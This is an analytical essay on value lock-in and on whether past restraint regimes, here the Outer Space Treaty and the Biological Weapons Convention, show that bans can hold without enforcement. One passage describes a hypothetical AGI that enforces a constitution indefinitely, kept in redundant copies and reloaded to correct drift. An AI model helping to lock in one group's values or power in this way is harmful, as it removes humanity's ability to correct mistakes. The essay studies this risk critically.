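# Voluntary restraint in space, biological weapons, genetic engineering and whaling as precedents for forbidding value lock-in

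## What is value lock-in, and why study past restraint?

Value lock-in is an event after which powerful actors' values are very unlikely to change outside a narrow range. Some philosophers who study the long-term future think it could happen this century. Today's values probably contain serious mistakes, as past values did, and a lock-in would preserve those mistakes for as long as civilisation lasts. These philosophers have proposed delaying any lock-in until humanity has had time to reflect.

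A rule forbidding value lock-in would have to restrain governments, companies and perhaps individuals who had the means to break it, and it is far from clear that they would comply unless forced. Four earlier agreements offer some evidence: the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming territory, the Biological Weapons Convention, the pause in genetic engineering research around the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. In each case, states or scientists agreed not to do something, with little or no enforcement.

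### Locking in values

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adopts a definition of global value lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By their definition, lock-in happens at a particular time if, before then, the powerful might still come to hold any of a wide range of values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and there is little chance that any of them will adopt values outside it.

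Because the definition concerns probability, a locked-in society can still change. It could swing between boom and bust forever, provided the swings stayed within a narrow band. A ruler might also be able to adopt new values but never do so, which is why MacAskill rejects definitions that depend on whether a society can escape. This flexibility leaves no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary lasting influence, so anyone drafting a ban would have to draw one.

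MacAskill's main example is a constitution that an AI system enforces. Suppose that after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), one country or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. The dominant power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. It then lets the AGI run the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputed cases. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that the system survives if one is destroyed. It also reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this check to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means.

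Earlier rulers lacked the tools to lock in their values. They died, they could not control what the next generation would believe, and foreign rivals or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill expects advanced technology to weaken each of these sources of change.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI would keep the same values just because it cannot die. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, cities and nations can also outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal, and that software rots even though it does not age. An undying AI's values might drift too. Reloading the original AI could in theory correct the drift, but only if engineers can give an AI a stable goal in the first place. This dispute matters less for a ban than one might expect, because an actor who merely believes that lock-in is possible has a reason to attempt it, and a failed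 attempt to control the world's future could do a lot of damage.

### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is worth pursuing. MacAskill described it in two interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the relevant passages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps ten billion people would debate what is of value for ten thousand years, or a million years in the second interview. MacAskill argues for such patience because even intelligent people who thought hard about ethics have been confidently wrong, as Aristotle was when he defended slavery.

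Toby Ord, another philosopher, makes the long reflection the second of three stages in a strategy for humanity. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord puts "existential security" first, a condition in which the risk of losing humanity's whole potential is low and stays low. Humanity then reflects, and acts on its conclusions only afterward. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the reflection could last for centuries and that people could pursue other projects during it.

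The restriction is therefore narrower than the name suggests. As MichaelA explains, people could still do minor things, and things they were already confident were good. They would have to postpone any step that might turn out to be a major and irreversible mistake, such as settling other star systems under rules that nobody could later revise. Some critics expect the restriction to spread. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that future generations might well read it as a curb on economic growth, and that people sheltered from commerce and competition would become worse at reasoning, including moral reasoning.

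MacAskill has since moved towards a shorter pause. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he treats a deliberate pause of several centuries as impossible. He suggests that a leading country might pause advanced AI development for one month, which its leaders might use to decide whether they needed another. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he still argued against fixing today's best guesses forever, and favoured settling on a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiment.

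The reflection, whatever its length, works only if everyone able to lock in values refrains. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill called good argument a weak force in cultural change and described the long reflection as a way to let that force guide which values people end up with. Because the force is weak, it needs time, and the outcome must stay open while it works. If one group imposes its values on the world in the thirtieth year, what others conclude in the fortieth makes no difference. A country that locked in values only within its own borders would do less harm, though Forethought notes that even this could become permanent if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of power.

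### The argument for enforcement

A ban on lock-in would be a restraint regime, meaning a shared rule, formal or informal, by which actors agree not to do something they can do or expect to be able to do. An actor defects when it does what the rule forbids, openly or in secret, while others keep to it. Enforcement is the use of penalties or force against a defector by the regime or by members acting for it. The argument that a ban on lock-in would need enforcement is as follows.

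1. At some point several actors will be able to lock in their values, or will expect to be able to soon.
2. Some of them stand to gain by moving first. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend and hard to conquer, for instance, whoever arrives first may keep them indefinitely, and those who waited will find them taken.
3. Some are already certain of their values and expect to learn nothing from reflection. To them delay looks reckless, because a rival might lock in something worse in the meantime.
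4. Others will misjudge the danger. Ord makes this point about AI: where estimates of a risk vary, the people who think it small are the ones who go ahead.
5. One successful defection may be enough to end the reflection for everybody.
6. The rule must therefore hold for every capable actor throughout the period. Since nobody can count on goodwill for that, some authority has to watch for preparations and be able to stop them, by force if necessary.

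The argument depends most on step 5, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that *n* actors could each lock in their values, and that each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in any given year. The chance that nobody does so in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). With ten actors and a yearly chance of one per cent each, the chance that nobody does so in a century is about 1 in 23,000. If *p* is one in ten thousand, that chance rises to about 90 per cent, but over MacAskill's ten thousand years it is only about 1 in 22,000.

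These numbers are invented for illustration, and real decisions are not independent, since governments copy one another's restraint and breaches. Still, the formula makes the disagreement easier to locate. Enforcement is one way to lower *p*, but how low *p* can go without it is an open question.

People on both sides of the debate about the long reflection accept that it would need some coercion. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take coordination strong and intrusive enough to count as a world government. Ord hopes for only the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, but even these would have to be able to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. When a reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could prevent unilateral action, and whether only a totalitarian world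 government could do it, MichaelA replied that probably nobody had a detailed answer. The worry is serious because an authority strong enough to forbid lock-in might itself cause it.

### Restraint without a policeman

However, important restraint has sometimes lasted even when nobody was ready to punish a breach. Steps 2 and 3 establish that some actors would be tempted to defect, but tempted actors do not always do so. A government may decide that the drawbacks of the forbidden activity outweigh its benefits, it may prefer a world in which nobody does it, or its own officials and scientists may refuse to take part.

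Some writers on AI also doubt that restraint is impossible. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common assumption that coordinating to limit the risk from AI is infeasible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic, especially about agreements between countries, but points out that there are many precedents for very large efforts once political will is strong. Precedents of restraint are also easy to overlook, because a weapon that a state decided against building may leave only a few memoranda.

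These four cases can't show how often voluntary restraint succeeds in general, because they are few and people remember them partly because they were unusual. They can show whether restraint is possible without an authority to enforce it, and what it depended on where it held.

| Regime | Year | What it forbade | Whom it bound | How others could check | Lawful ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
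| Outer Space Treaty (territorial ban) | 1967 | National claims to territory in space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies | States that joined | Reciprocal visits to stations on the Moon and other bodies; no inspectorate | Withdrawal on one year's notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened 1972, in force 1975 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | States that joined | No routine inspections; consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Withdrawal on three months' notice; an exemption for protective and other peaceful work |
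| Asilomar pause | 1974–75 | Certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists join together from different sources) | Nobody in law; an appeal to scientists worldwide | No formal means | No legal duty, so no formal exit |
| Commercial whaling moratorium | Agreed 1982, in effect from the 1985–86 season | Killing whales for commercial purposes | Members of the International Whaling Commission that did not object | Mainly members' reports of their own catches | Objection, permits for scientific whaling, withdrawal |

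The four regimes differ in how much anyone checks compliance and, separately, in how much anyone punishes violations, so calling them all "voluntary" should not be taken to mean that nobody does either.

A rule is voluntary if it binds only those who choose to accept it. Every treaty is voluntary in that sense, but a state that has joined one has a legal duty to keep it. The biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974 had no such duty. The whaling moratorium is harder to classify. States join the Whaling Commission freely, but the Commission adopts such rules by a three-quarters vote, and they bind even members that voted against them unless those members object in time.

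Verification is how parties check that others keep a rule, and how much of it a regime needs depends on the forbidden act. The ban on territorial claims in space needs almost no inspection, because a state that claims part of the Moon must say so for the claim to give it title against anyone. Biological weapons are harder to check, because a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons may look from outside much like one that works on vaccines. Whaling falls in between, because whalers need ships and customers, which are hard to hide, but a crew can misreport what it killed.

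None of the four regimes has its own body that can punish a state that defects. A complaint about biological weapons goes to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, and the Whaling Commission cannot fine anyone. Penalties may still come from outside the regime, such as one country's trade sanctions or a research funder's conditions. We call these outside pressure, because counting them as enforcement would hide how little the regimes could do by themselves.

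A regime can have verification without enforcement. If a government openly reports a whale catch that breaks the rules, the Commission has no penalty to apply. Enforcement can also exist without verification, though at a different level. Many states will imprison a citizen who makes a biological weapon, but no inspector routinely checks the states themselves. Step 6 calls for both surveillance and force. If a regime broke down because nobody could see the cheating, its failure is weak evidence that it needed heavier punishments.

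Past restraint is harder to assess when countries had a legal exit, meaning a lawful way out of a rule through an objection, reservation, exemption or withdrawal. A country that objected to the whaling moratorium in time and kept hunting broke no rule, though it did what the moratorium was meant to stop. A similar clause could entirely defeat the purpose of a ban on lock-in, because a government could give a year's notice, withdraw, and then lawfully lock in its values for everyone else.

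## Why has no state claimed territory in space?

No government has formally claimed land on the Moon or any other body in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids such claims but sets no penalty for making one. This is the cleanest record of the four regimes, but it is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves, because for most of the time since 1967 no country could have held lunar land. The United States and China now both plan lunar bases meant to last for decades.

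### The words of the ban

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of outer space, including the Moon and the planets. The text published by UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office, rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...".

On Earth, when states wanted land they regarded as unowned, they usually claimed it and then settled or governed it until other states accepted the claim. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, neither claiming nor occupying a place in space can make it a state's territory. A country may build a station on the Moon and, under Article VIII, keep jurisdiction over it, but the ground underneath never becomes the country's territory, however long the station stands.

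The ban on "national" appropriation does not mention private owners, but Article VI closes most of that gap by making each state responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space and requiring it to authorise and supervise them. A private title to lunar land would also need a court to uphold it, and a state whose courts did so would find it hard to deny that it was itself appropriating the land.

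Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state leave on a year's notice. Many lawyers think the treaty's ban on claiming territory has also become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they belong to the treaty. A government that left to claim territory would therefore still face a legal objection, but little else. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) point out in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the treaty, which has 118 parties, relies on goodwill and has no mechanism that can settle a dispute conclusively.

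### Agreeing before anyone had arrived

Lawyers began arguing about who could own space before anybody had reached it, and some thought the discussion premature. Buono (2025) recounts in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, that the US Navy's chief lawyer compared the discussion to writing a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others thought the atomic bomb showed the need to agree on rules early, because governments had failed to put nuclear weapons under international control in the 1940s and had lost the chance once the arms race was under way.

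Those who wanted early rules on territory in space prevailed. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already frozen territorial claims in Antarctica. A UN resolution in 1961 declared celestial bodies free for all to explore and not subject to national claims, and the General Assembly repeated the principle in its 1963 Declaration of Legal Principles. But these resolutions did not bind states as a treaty would. In December 1965 the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, predicted that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Less than two months later a Soviet probe made the first soft landing there, and State Department officials began to worry that astronauts might reach the Moon before a treaty was ready.

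President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts on the same day in June, and both outlawed territorial claims. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent of the text when talks opened. They spent the summer and autumn negotiating other matters, chiefly the right to inspect each other's lunar bases and access to satellite-tracking stations on Earth. The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously in December, and the US Senate followed in April 1967 by 88 votes to none.

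The superpowers had several reasons to give up claims so readily. A State Department paper that Buono quotes warned that claims would carry existing conflicts beyond the Earth and restrict American access to celestial bodies. Neither side could be sure of winning the race, so each had to consider what would happen if the other landed first and shut it out. The ban protected the loser, and the winner would give up little because it would still have the prestige. The law professor Jack Wright Nelson, in McGill University's *After Artemis II* (2026), credits the 1963 declaration with making the race a contest to reach the Moon first rather than to claim it first. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also wanted a quick agreement to show that the two countries could still cooperate during the Vietnam War.

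William Tubman, the president of Liberia, went much further. He proposed a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration itself, because he thought human knowledge had outrun human understanding and that people ought "to pause and reflect" before continuing. His argument is close to the one philosophers now make for a long reflection. The countries racing to the Moon were willing to promise not to own it, but they did not stop trying to reach it.

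Historians disagree about how much say countries like Liberia had. Buono credits them with changes such as moving the promise that space activity would benefit all countries from the preamble into Article I, where it had legal force. But van Eijk (2025), in *The exclusive making of space law*, argues that the process largely shut them out. A committee of 28 states drafted both the 1963 declaration and the treaty, and van Eijk says obstacles ranging from the UN's handling of documents to racial segregation in the United States kept Third World delegates from participating meaningfully. Some countries outside that committee later made the boldest challenge to Article II.

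### Flags, an orbit and a failed sequel

Twelve American astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and they planted a US flag at each of the six landing sites. Explorers on Earth had often planted flags to claim land, but Congress wrote into a 1969 law that the flag was a gesture of national pride and not a claim of sovereignty. The astronauts also brought home about 380 kilograms of rock and soil, which the US government has treated as its own property ever since. The Soviet Union likewise kept the soil that its robots collected, and hardly anyone objected to either country doing so.

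The challenge came in December 1976, when Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries met in Bogotá and declared that the stretches of geostationary orbit above them were part of their national territory, and that anyone who wanted to put a satellite there would need their permission. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays over one spot. That makes the orbit extremely useful for communications, but room in it is limited.

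The Bogotá Declaration gave legal reasons for this. Its signatories called the orbit a natural resource of the countries beneath it, because it depends on the Earth's gravity. They denied that Article II applied to the orbit, because the treaty had never defined where outer space begins. They also complained that "free use" in practice meant use by the few countries that could afford rockets. None of the four countries named above had sat on the committee that drafted the treaty.

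Other states rejected the claim, and satellite operators kept launching without asking permission. No one had to punish the claimants, since they couldn't keep anybody out and a title that nobody recognises is of little use. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country, with no visible effect on the satellites there. The episode suggests that a ban on territorial claims can survive defiance by weak states, but we can learn less from it about a claimant that could physically hold what it claimed.

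The space powers readily gave up ownership of territory in space in 1967, but they would not give up the resources it might contain. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would let states exploit lunar resources only under an international regime that shared the benefits equitably, with special regard for poorer countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all stayed out. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy (2023), in *The Artemis Accords*, counted only eighteen parties in March 2023, none of them a space-faring nation, and Saudi Arabia had given notice in January that it was leaving. Buono attributes the failure to the superpowers' insistence on their right to exploit what they found.

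### Is mining a form of appropriation?

The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law that entitles American citizens to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" resources they obtain in space. The same law denies that the United States is thereby claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. The most important open dispute about the ban is whether a government can grant these rights without breaching Article II.

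The American case starts from Article I, which makes space free for "exploration and use by all States", and takes "use" to include consumption. On this reading, Article II protects resources only while they are in place. Once somebody digs up a tonne of ice, it belongs to them, just as a fishing crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The Moon rocks support this reading, since two governments took lunar material and treated it as theirs, and no others seriously protested. There is also a practical argument that crews on a long stay would need local water to drink and to split into rocket fuel, so a freedom to use the Moon would be of little use if it excluded the water.

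Opponents answer that "use" in 1967 did not obviously include commercial exploitation, and that the same article requires space activity to benefit all countries. They also object to how legal title arises, and one expert whom Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy cite argues that a state cannot simply apply its national law to protect mining businesses in an area that belongs to everyone. The comparison with fishing is weakened by the fact that fish move and breed, while the ice in a lunar crater does neither. A company that extracts all the ice has taken what made the crater worth having, so it hardly matters who owns the ground afterward.

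The American reading of the treaty's words seems defensible, at least for small amounts of a resource. It is least convincing where the resource is scarce and found in a few known places, as it is at the Moon's south pole.

The United States has built support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that NASA and the State Department drew up with seven other countries in 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. They apply only to governments' civil activities (*Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, 2026), so they don't cover companies or armed forces. Membership had reached 70 by July 2026 and 78 by 28 October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). China has not signed, and US law would be an obstacle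 if it wished to join.

A UN working group is drafting non-binding principles on space resources, due by 2027. Its April 2026 draft repeats the Accords' formula almost word for word, but adds in brackets that the extraction must fully comply with the principles. Nelson observes that the word "inherently" lets states with opposed views sign the same sentence, because it leaves open the possibility that some extraction might be appropriation. Russia, which never joined the Moon Agreement, wants the group to treat it as part of existing law and to consider an international authority like the one that governs deep-seabed mining. The United States told the UN in April that it was counterproductive to discuss sharing benefits nobody had yet produced.

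### Keeping others at a distance

The Accords also provide for "safety zones", areas around an operation where another party's activity could reasonably cause harmful interference. A spacecraft landing on the Moon blasts out dust and gravel at great speed, and with no air to slow the debris, it could wreck another party's equipment a considerable distance away. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to act with "due regard" for one another, and a published zone shows where that duty applies to a particular operation. The Accords require a state to end its zone when the operation ends, and signatories promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

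But the Accords set no maximum size or duration for a zone, so the zone around a mine could last as long as the mine operates, even if that is fifty years. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy compare these zones with the safety zones, limited to a radius of 500 metres, that the law of the sea lets coastal states declare around offshore installations. On the Moon, a zone must be reasonable and follow accepted engineering practice, and the state that wants the zone makes the first judgement about both.

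China has proposed at the UN that no state should have the right to occupy a resource area permanently so as to exclude others, or to hold adjacent areas that it is not using. The proposal doesn't mention safety zones, but Nelson reads it as a criticism of how they might work. In 2018 the White House science office acknowledged a similar concern, that others might see US rules protecting the Apollo landing sites as a pretext for securing indefinite rights over lunar territory.

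A zone is compatible with Article II if a rival can still enter after giving notice and taking sensible precautions, but it looks much more like territory if nobody may enter without the owner's consent.

### Bases meant to stay

These questions will soon have practical answers. The White House's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, calls for returning Americans to the Moon by 2028 and, by 2030, setting up the first parts of a permanent outpost and having a nuclear reactor ready to launch to the lunar surface. Artemis II flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NASA plans to practise docking with the new commercial landers in 2027 and to land a crew in 2028. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and is planning a research station with Russia. Thirteen countries take part in the station project, and three of them (Senegal, Serbia and Thailand) have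 also signed the Artemis Accords. The project's governing principles are not public.

Both programmes are interested in the south pole, where a few high ridges receive sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that may hold ice. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first arrivals to take the best sites and leave later ones to work around them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race*, the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon said at a symposium in October 2026 that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory and that she wants nations to agree on clearer rules.

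In September this year, President Trump posted a picture of the Moon with the words "The Moon is Ours", which Milovanovic (2026), in *Trump claims the US owns the moon*, called a violation of the treaty. A social media caption with no legal act behind it probably doesn't count as a claim of sovereignty, and the formal document that followed was more carefully worded. On 3 November Trump proclaimed an "American Declaration of Freedom in Space", which describes the solar system and everything beyond it as "the province of all humans" and open to a permanent American presence, consistent with the country's international obligations. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, notes that it provides neither direction nor funding. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that "the province of all humans" fits the 1967 treaty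 and does not make space a global commons in law.

Some supporters of the programme hope that it will gradually weaken the treaty. In Behind the Black's *Paraguay becomes the 67th nation to sign Artemis Accords* (2026), the space writer Robert Zimmerman describes the Accords as a first step towards overcoming the limits on private property. He expects the American base to run under an American legal framework, even if nobody admits it at first. This is one blogger's reading of official hints, but it describes a way to weaken the treaty without anyone announcing a claim.

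Under Article II, a state cannot gain title to territory in space by occupying it, however long it stays. In practice, though, a long occupation might come close to ownership. Nelson shows that other provisions together let a state place a station on the Moon, keep jurisdiction over it, expect others to avoid harmful interference, and receive visitors only by prior arrangement. A country could do all this for forty years on the best-lit ridge at the pole, with a reactor, an ice mine and a safety zone around both. It could not sell the ridge, and it would have no right to keep others off after it left, but while it stayed it would have most of what an owner wants.

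Control through occupation weakens one of the ban's great advantages, that nobody can claim land in secret, because it can grow one installation at a time, each with a plausible scientific or safety reason. Other states would have to judge whether a zone was larger than the work required, or whether equipment was there to do a job or just to hold the ground. They could ask to visit, but the treaty gives no one the authority to rule on what they find.

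### How much did the treaty restrain?

The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary, and mocked the diplomats for celebrating as if armed astronauts would otherwise have fought a colonial war on the Moon. The political scientist Everett Dolman described it as a slick manoeuvre that bought the United States time and "checked Soviet expansion". If the treaty did check Soviet expansion, it restrained at least one state, whatever the Americans' motives. McDougall's objection is more damaging because it implies that there was nothing to restrain.

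Much evidence supports McDougall. Neither superpower had the means to settle the Moon, and newspapers said at the time that the treaty banned things nobody wanted to do. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assured senators that the treaty would not limit American military activity in space. Its wording also left its strongest members much freedom to act. *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move*, in The Space Review, describes this as deliberate.

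The Soviet Union did have something to lose from the treaty's separate ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Two days before the signing ceremony, it successfully tested a missile designed to carry a warhead into a partial orbit and drop it on its target. The US defence secretary argued that this was not a breach because the missile did not complete a full orbit, and American officials avoided accusing the Soviet Union partly for fear of discrediting the treaty. Soviet testing stopped in 1971. A Russian military report later attributed the programme's slowdown to America's lack of effective missile defences and did not credit the treaty.

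Buono nevertheless thinks the treaty mattered. US Air Force leaders had imagined the Moon as a battleground in the years before it, and without an agreed principle, rivalry might have pushed governments towards such plans. Buono presents this possibility as reasonable speculation, and it can hardly be more than that, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. The general who reassured the senators also told them that world opinion would weigh on a state considering breaking the treaty.

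Governments' later statements about space are better evidence. Congress said that the Apollo flags were not a claim to territory, and that its law giving miners ownership of what they dig up was not one either. The Artemis Accords affirm Article II while narrowing its reach, and even a proclamation about America's destiny among the stars promises to respect international obligations. Officials would not keep writing these disclaimers if they could claim territory openly without consequences. Those consequences have probably helped to keep annexation off the agenda, though they have never had to outweigh a large prize, and they have done little to stop states from seeking the benefits of ownership under other names. McDougall is right that states gave up little by accepting the ban in 1967. A country would give up considerably more if it had spent billions on the best ridge at the lunar south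 pole and had to let a rival build next door.

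## What happened when biological weapons were banned without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to make or keep biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Most of its members seem to have obeyed it. The Soviet Union, which helped write it, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing and hid most of it for nearly two decades. A state can run a weapons laboratory in secret, unlike a claim to lunar territory, so the convention is a harder test of voluntary restraint than the space treaty.

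### A ban that depends on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them, and several reserved the right to use them in retaliation. Parties to the convention, in force since March 1975, promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). They also give up weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war. Article II requires them to destroy whatever they already have or turn it to peaceful use.

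The convention does not list forbidden germs or set maximum amounts. A laboratory may grow a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal if the staff mean to put it in a weapon, or if they hold far more than the vaccine work could need. This broad wording covers organisms that nobody had discovered or made in 1972. It also means that a breach may depend mainly on intent, which outsiders can rarely see. Article I does not mention research, so a government can study how an enemy might attack it, describe the work as defence, and come quite close to developing a weapon before it clearly breaks the rule.

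A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of releasing a crop pest over the island, and the states that met to discuss the charge reached no firm conclusion. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The complaint should include all possible evidence, but the accuser has no right to search the other country's laboratories for it. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

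Only Russia has ever lodged such a complaint with the UN Security Council. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was conducting military biological work in Ukraine, although UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme there. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* gives the vote on the Russian resolution as two in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, Britain and France) and ten abstentions. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto. The vote suggests that the Council can reject a weak accusation, but nobody knows how it would handle a strong one, because the governments that believed they had a strong case against the Soviet Union never brought it.

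### An arsenal the United States could spare

The convention lacks inspections partly because the United States had already given up the weapons without asking for any. By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them, including those meant only to incapacitate. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

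Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the US programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, but Nixon's advisers saw little use for the weapons. Disease acts slowly and unpredictably, and it may infect the attacker's own side. The United States could also answer any attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would do so if anyone used germs against the country.

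Another reason to stop was that biological weapons were expected to be much cheaper than nuclear ones, so American research might show poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed this argument in Washington. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) recounts that Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, and that he spoke to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger after running into him at an airport. The National Security Council then agreed overwhelmingly that the weapons were unnecessary.

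The Nixon Foundation also writes that the United States would "stop all research", but work on defences continued, and the convention later allowed it for everyone. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small quantity of toxins despite the president's order to destroy them.

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 but conceded that nobody could reliably verify one, because the same laboratories and equipment can be used for medicine and for weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. The United States could have insisted on inspections, but its officials reasoned that a country would gain little by cheating, because biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

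The flaw in this reasoning was to judge the temptation to cheat by what the weapons were worth to the United States, when the Soviet leadership valued them more highly.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while serving as one of the treaty's three official keepers. The armed forces ran their own laboratories, but the government gave much of the new work to Biopreparat, an organisation it founded in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat.

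The Soviet Union seems to have had several motives. Leading Soviet biologists persuaded the government that the new genetic methods would have military uses, which won funding for a field that Stalin's politics had badly damaged. If the Americans really had disarmed, the Soviet Union would have the only large biological arsenal. But many Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the American work had continued in secret.

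Alibek said that he too had believed the United States was running a secret biological weapons programme, and that he changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found none. The lack of inspections had hidden American compliance as well as Soviet cheating. A government that disarms under such a treaty has no routine way to prove it, so its rivals may keep arming against a programme that no longer exists.

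### An outbreak in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Urals that is now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because livestock in the region sometimes caught the disease. The KGB took away hospital records.

American intelligence analysts suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva, and the Soviet government repeated the story about the meat. The United States did not pursue the matter further under the convention. A complaint to the Security Council would have faced a Soviet veto.

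Western scientists disagreed about the evidence. Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought the Soviet account might well be true, and in 1988 a group of Soviet doctors toured the United States to present it. Meselson could take a research team to the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two local pathologists had secretly kept notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team interviewed families, mapped where the victims had been in the first days of April, and compared the map with weather records. On one day the wind had blown from the military compound along a narrow strip of the city, and most of the victims had lived or worked inside that strip. Animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

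The Sverdlovsk case shows that large violations do not always come to light on their own. The programme had killed dozens of people in a major city, close to the laboratory responsible, yet a false explanation kept the cause in dispute for thirteen years. The evidence that settled it came from the site and from local residents, and the convention gave other countries no right of access to either.

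A death in Siberia this year has raised a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Russian officials deny that plague killed a worker at a plague laboratory. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization wants to know what caused her pneumonia and why the authorities at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. The United States formally asked Russia for more information in October, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026). The death is not evidence of a weapons programme. Russia's anti-plague institutes do real public health work, but some also supported the Soviet weapons effort, so foreign experts are reluctant to trust an official denial.

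### Defectors and visits

Western governments learned how big the Soviet programme was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had thought. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. The British and American governments raised Pasechnik's account with Mikhail Gorbachev privately, partly because they did not want to weaken him at home. Their specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and were not convinced by their hosts' denials.

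In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. That year he also admitted that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. In September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open sites to one another, in what became known as the trilateral process. American and British teams visited several non-military Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited American and British sites in return and voiced suspicions of their own. But the three governments never settled the rules for visits to military laboratories, and the process petered out in the mid-1990s.

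The key military sites remain closed to outsiders, according to the U.S. State Department's yearly report on arms control compliance (2025). The department adds that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. It judges that Russia absorbed that programme and never dismantled it.

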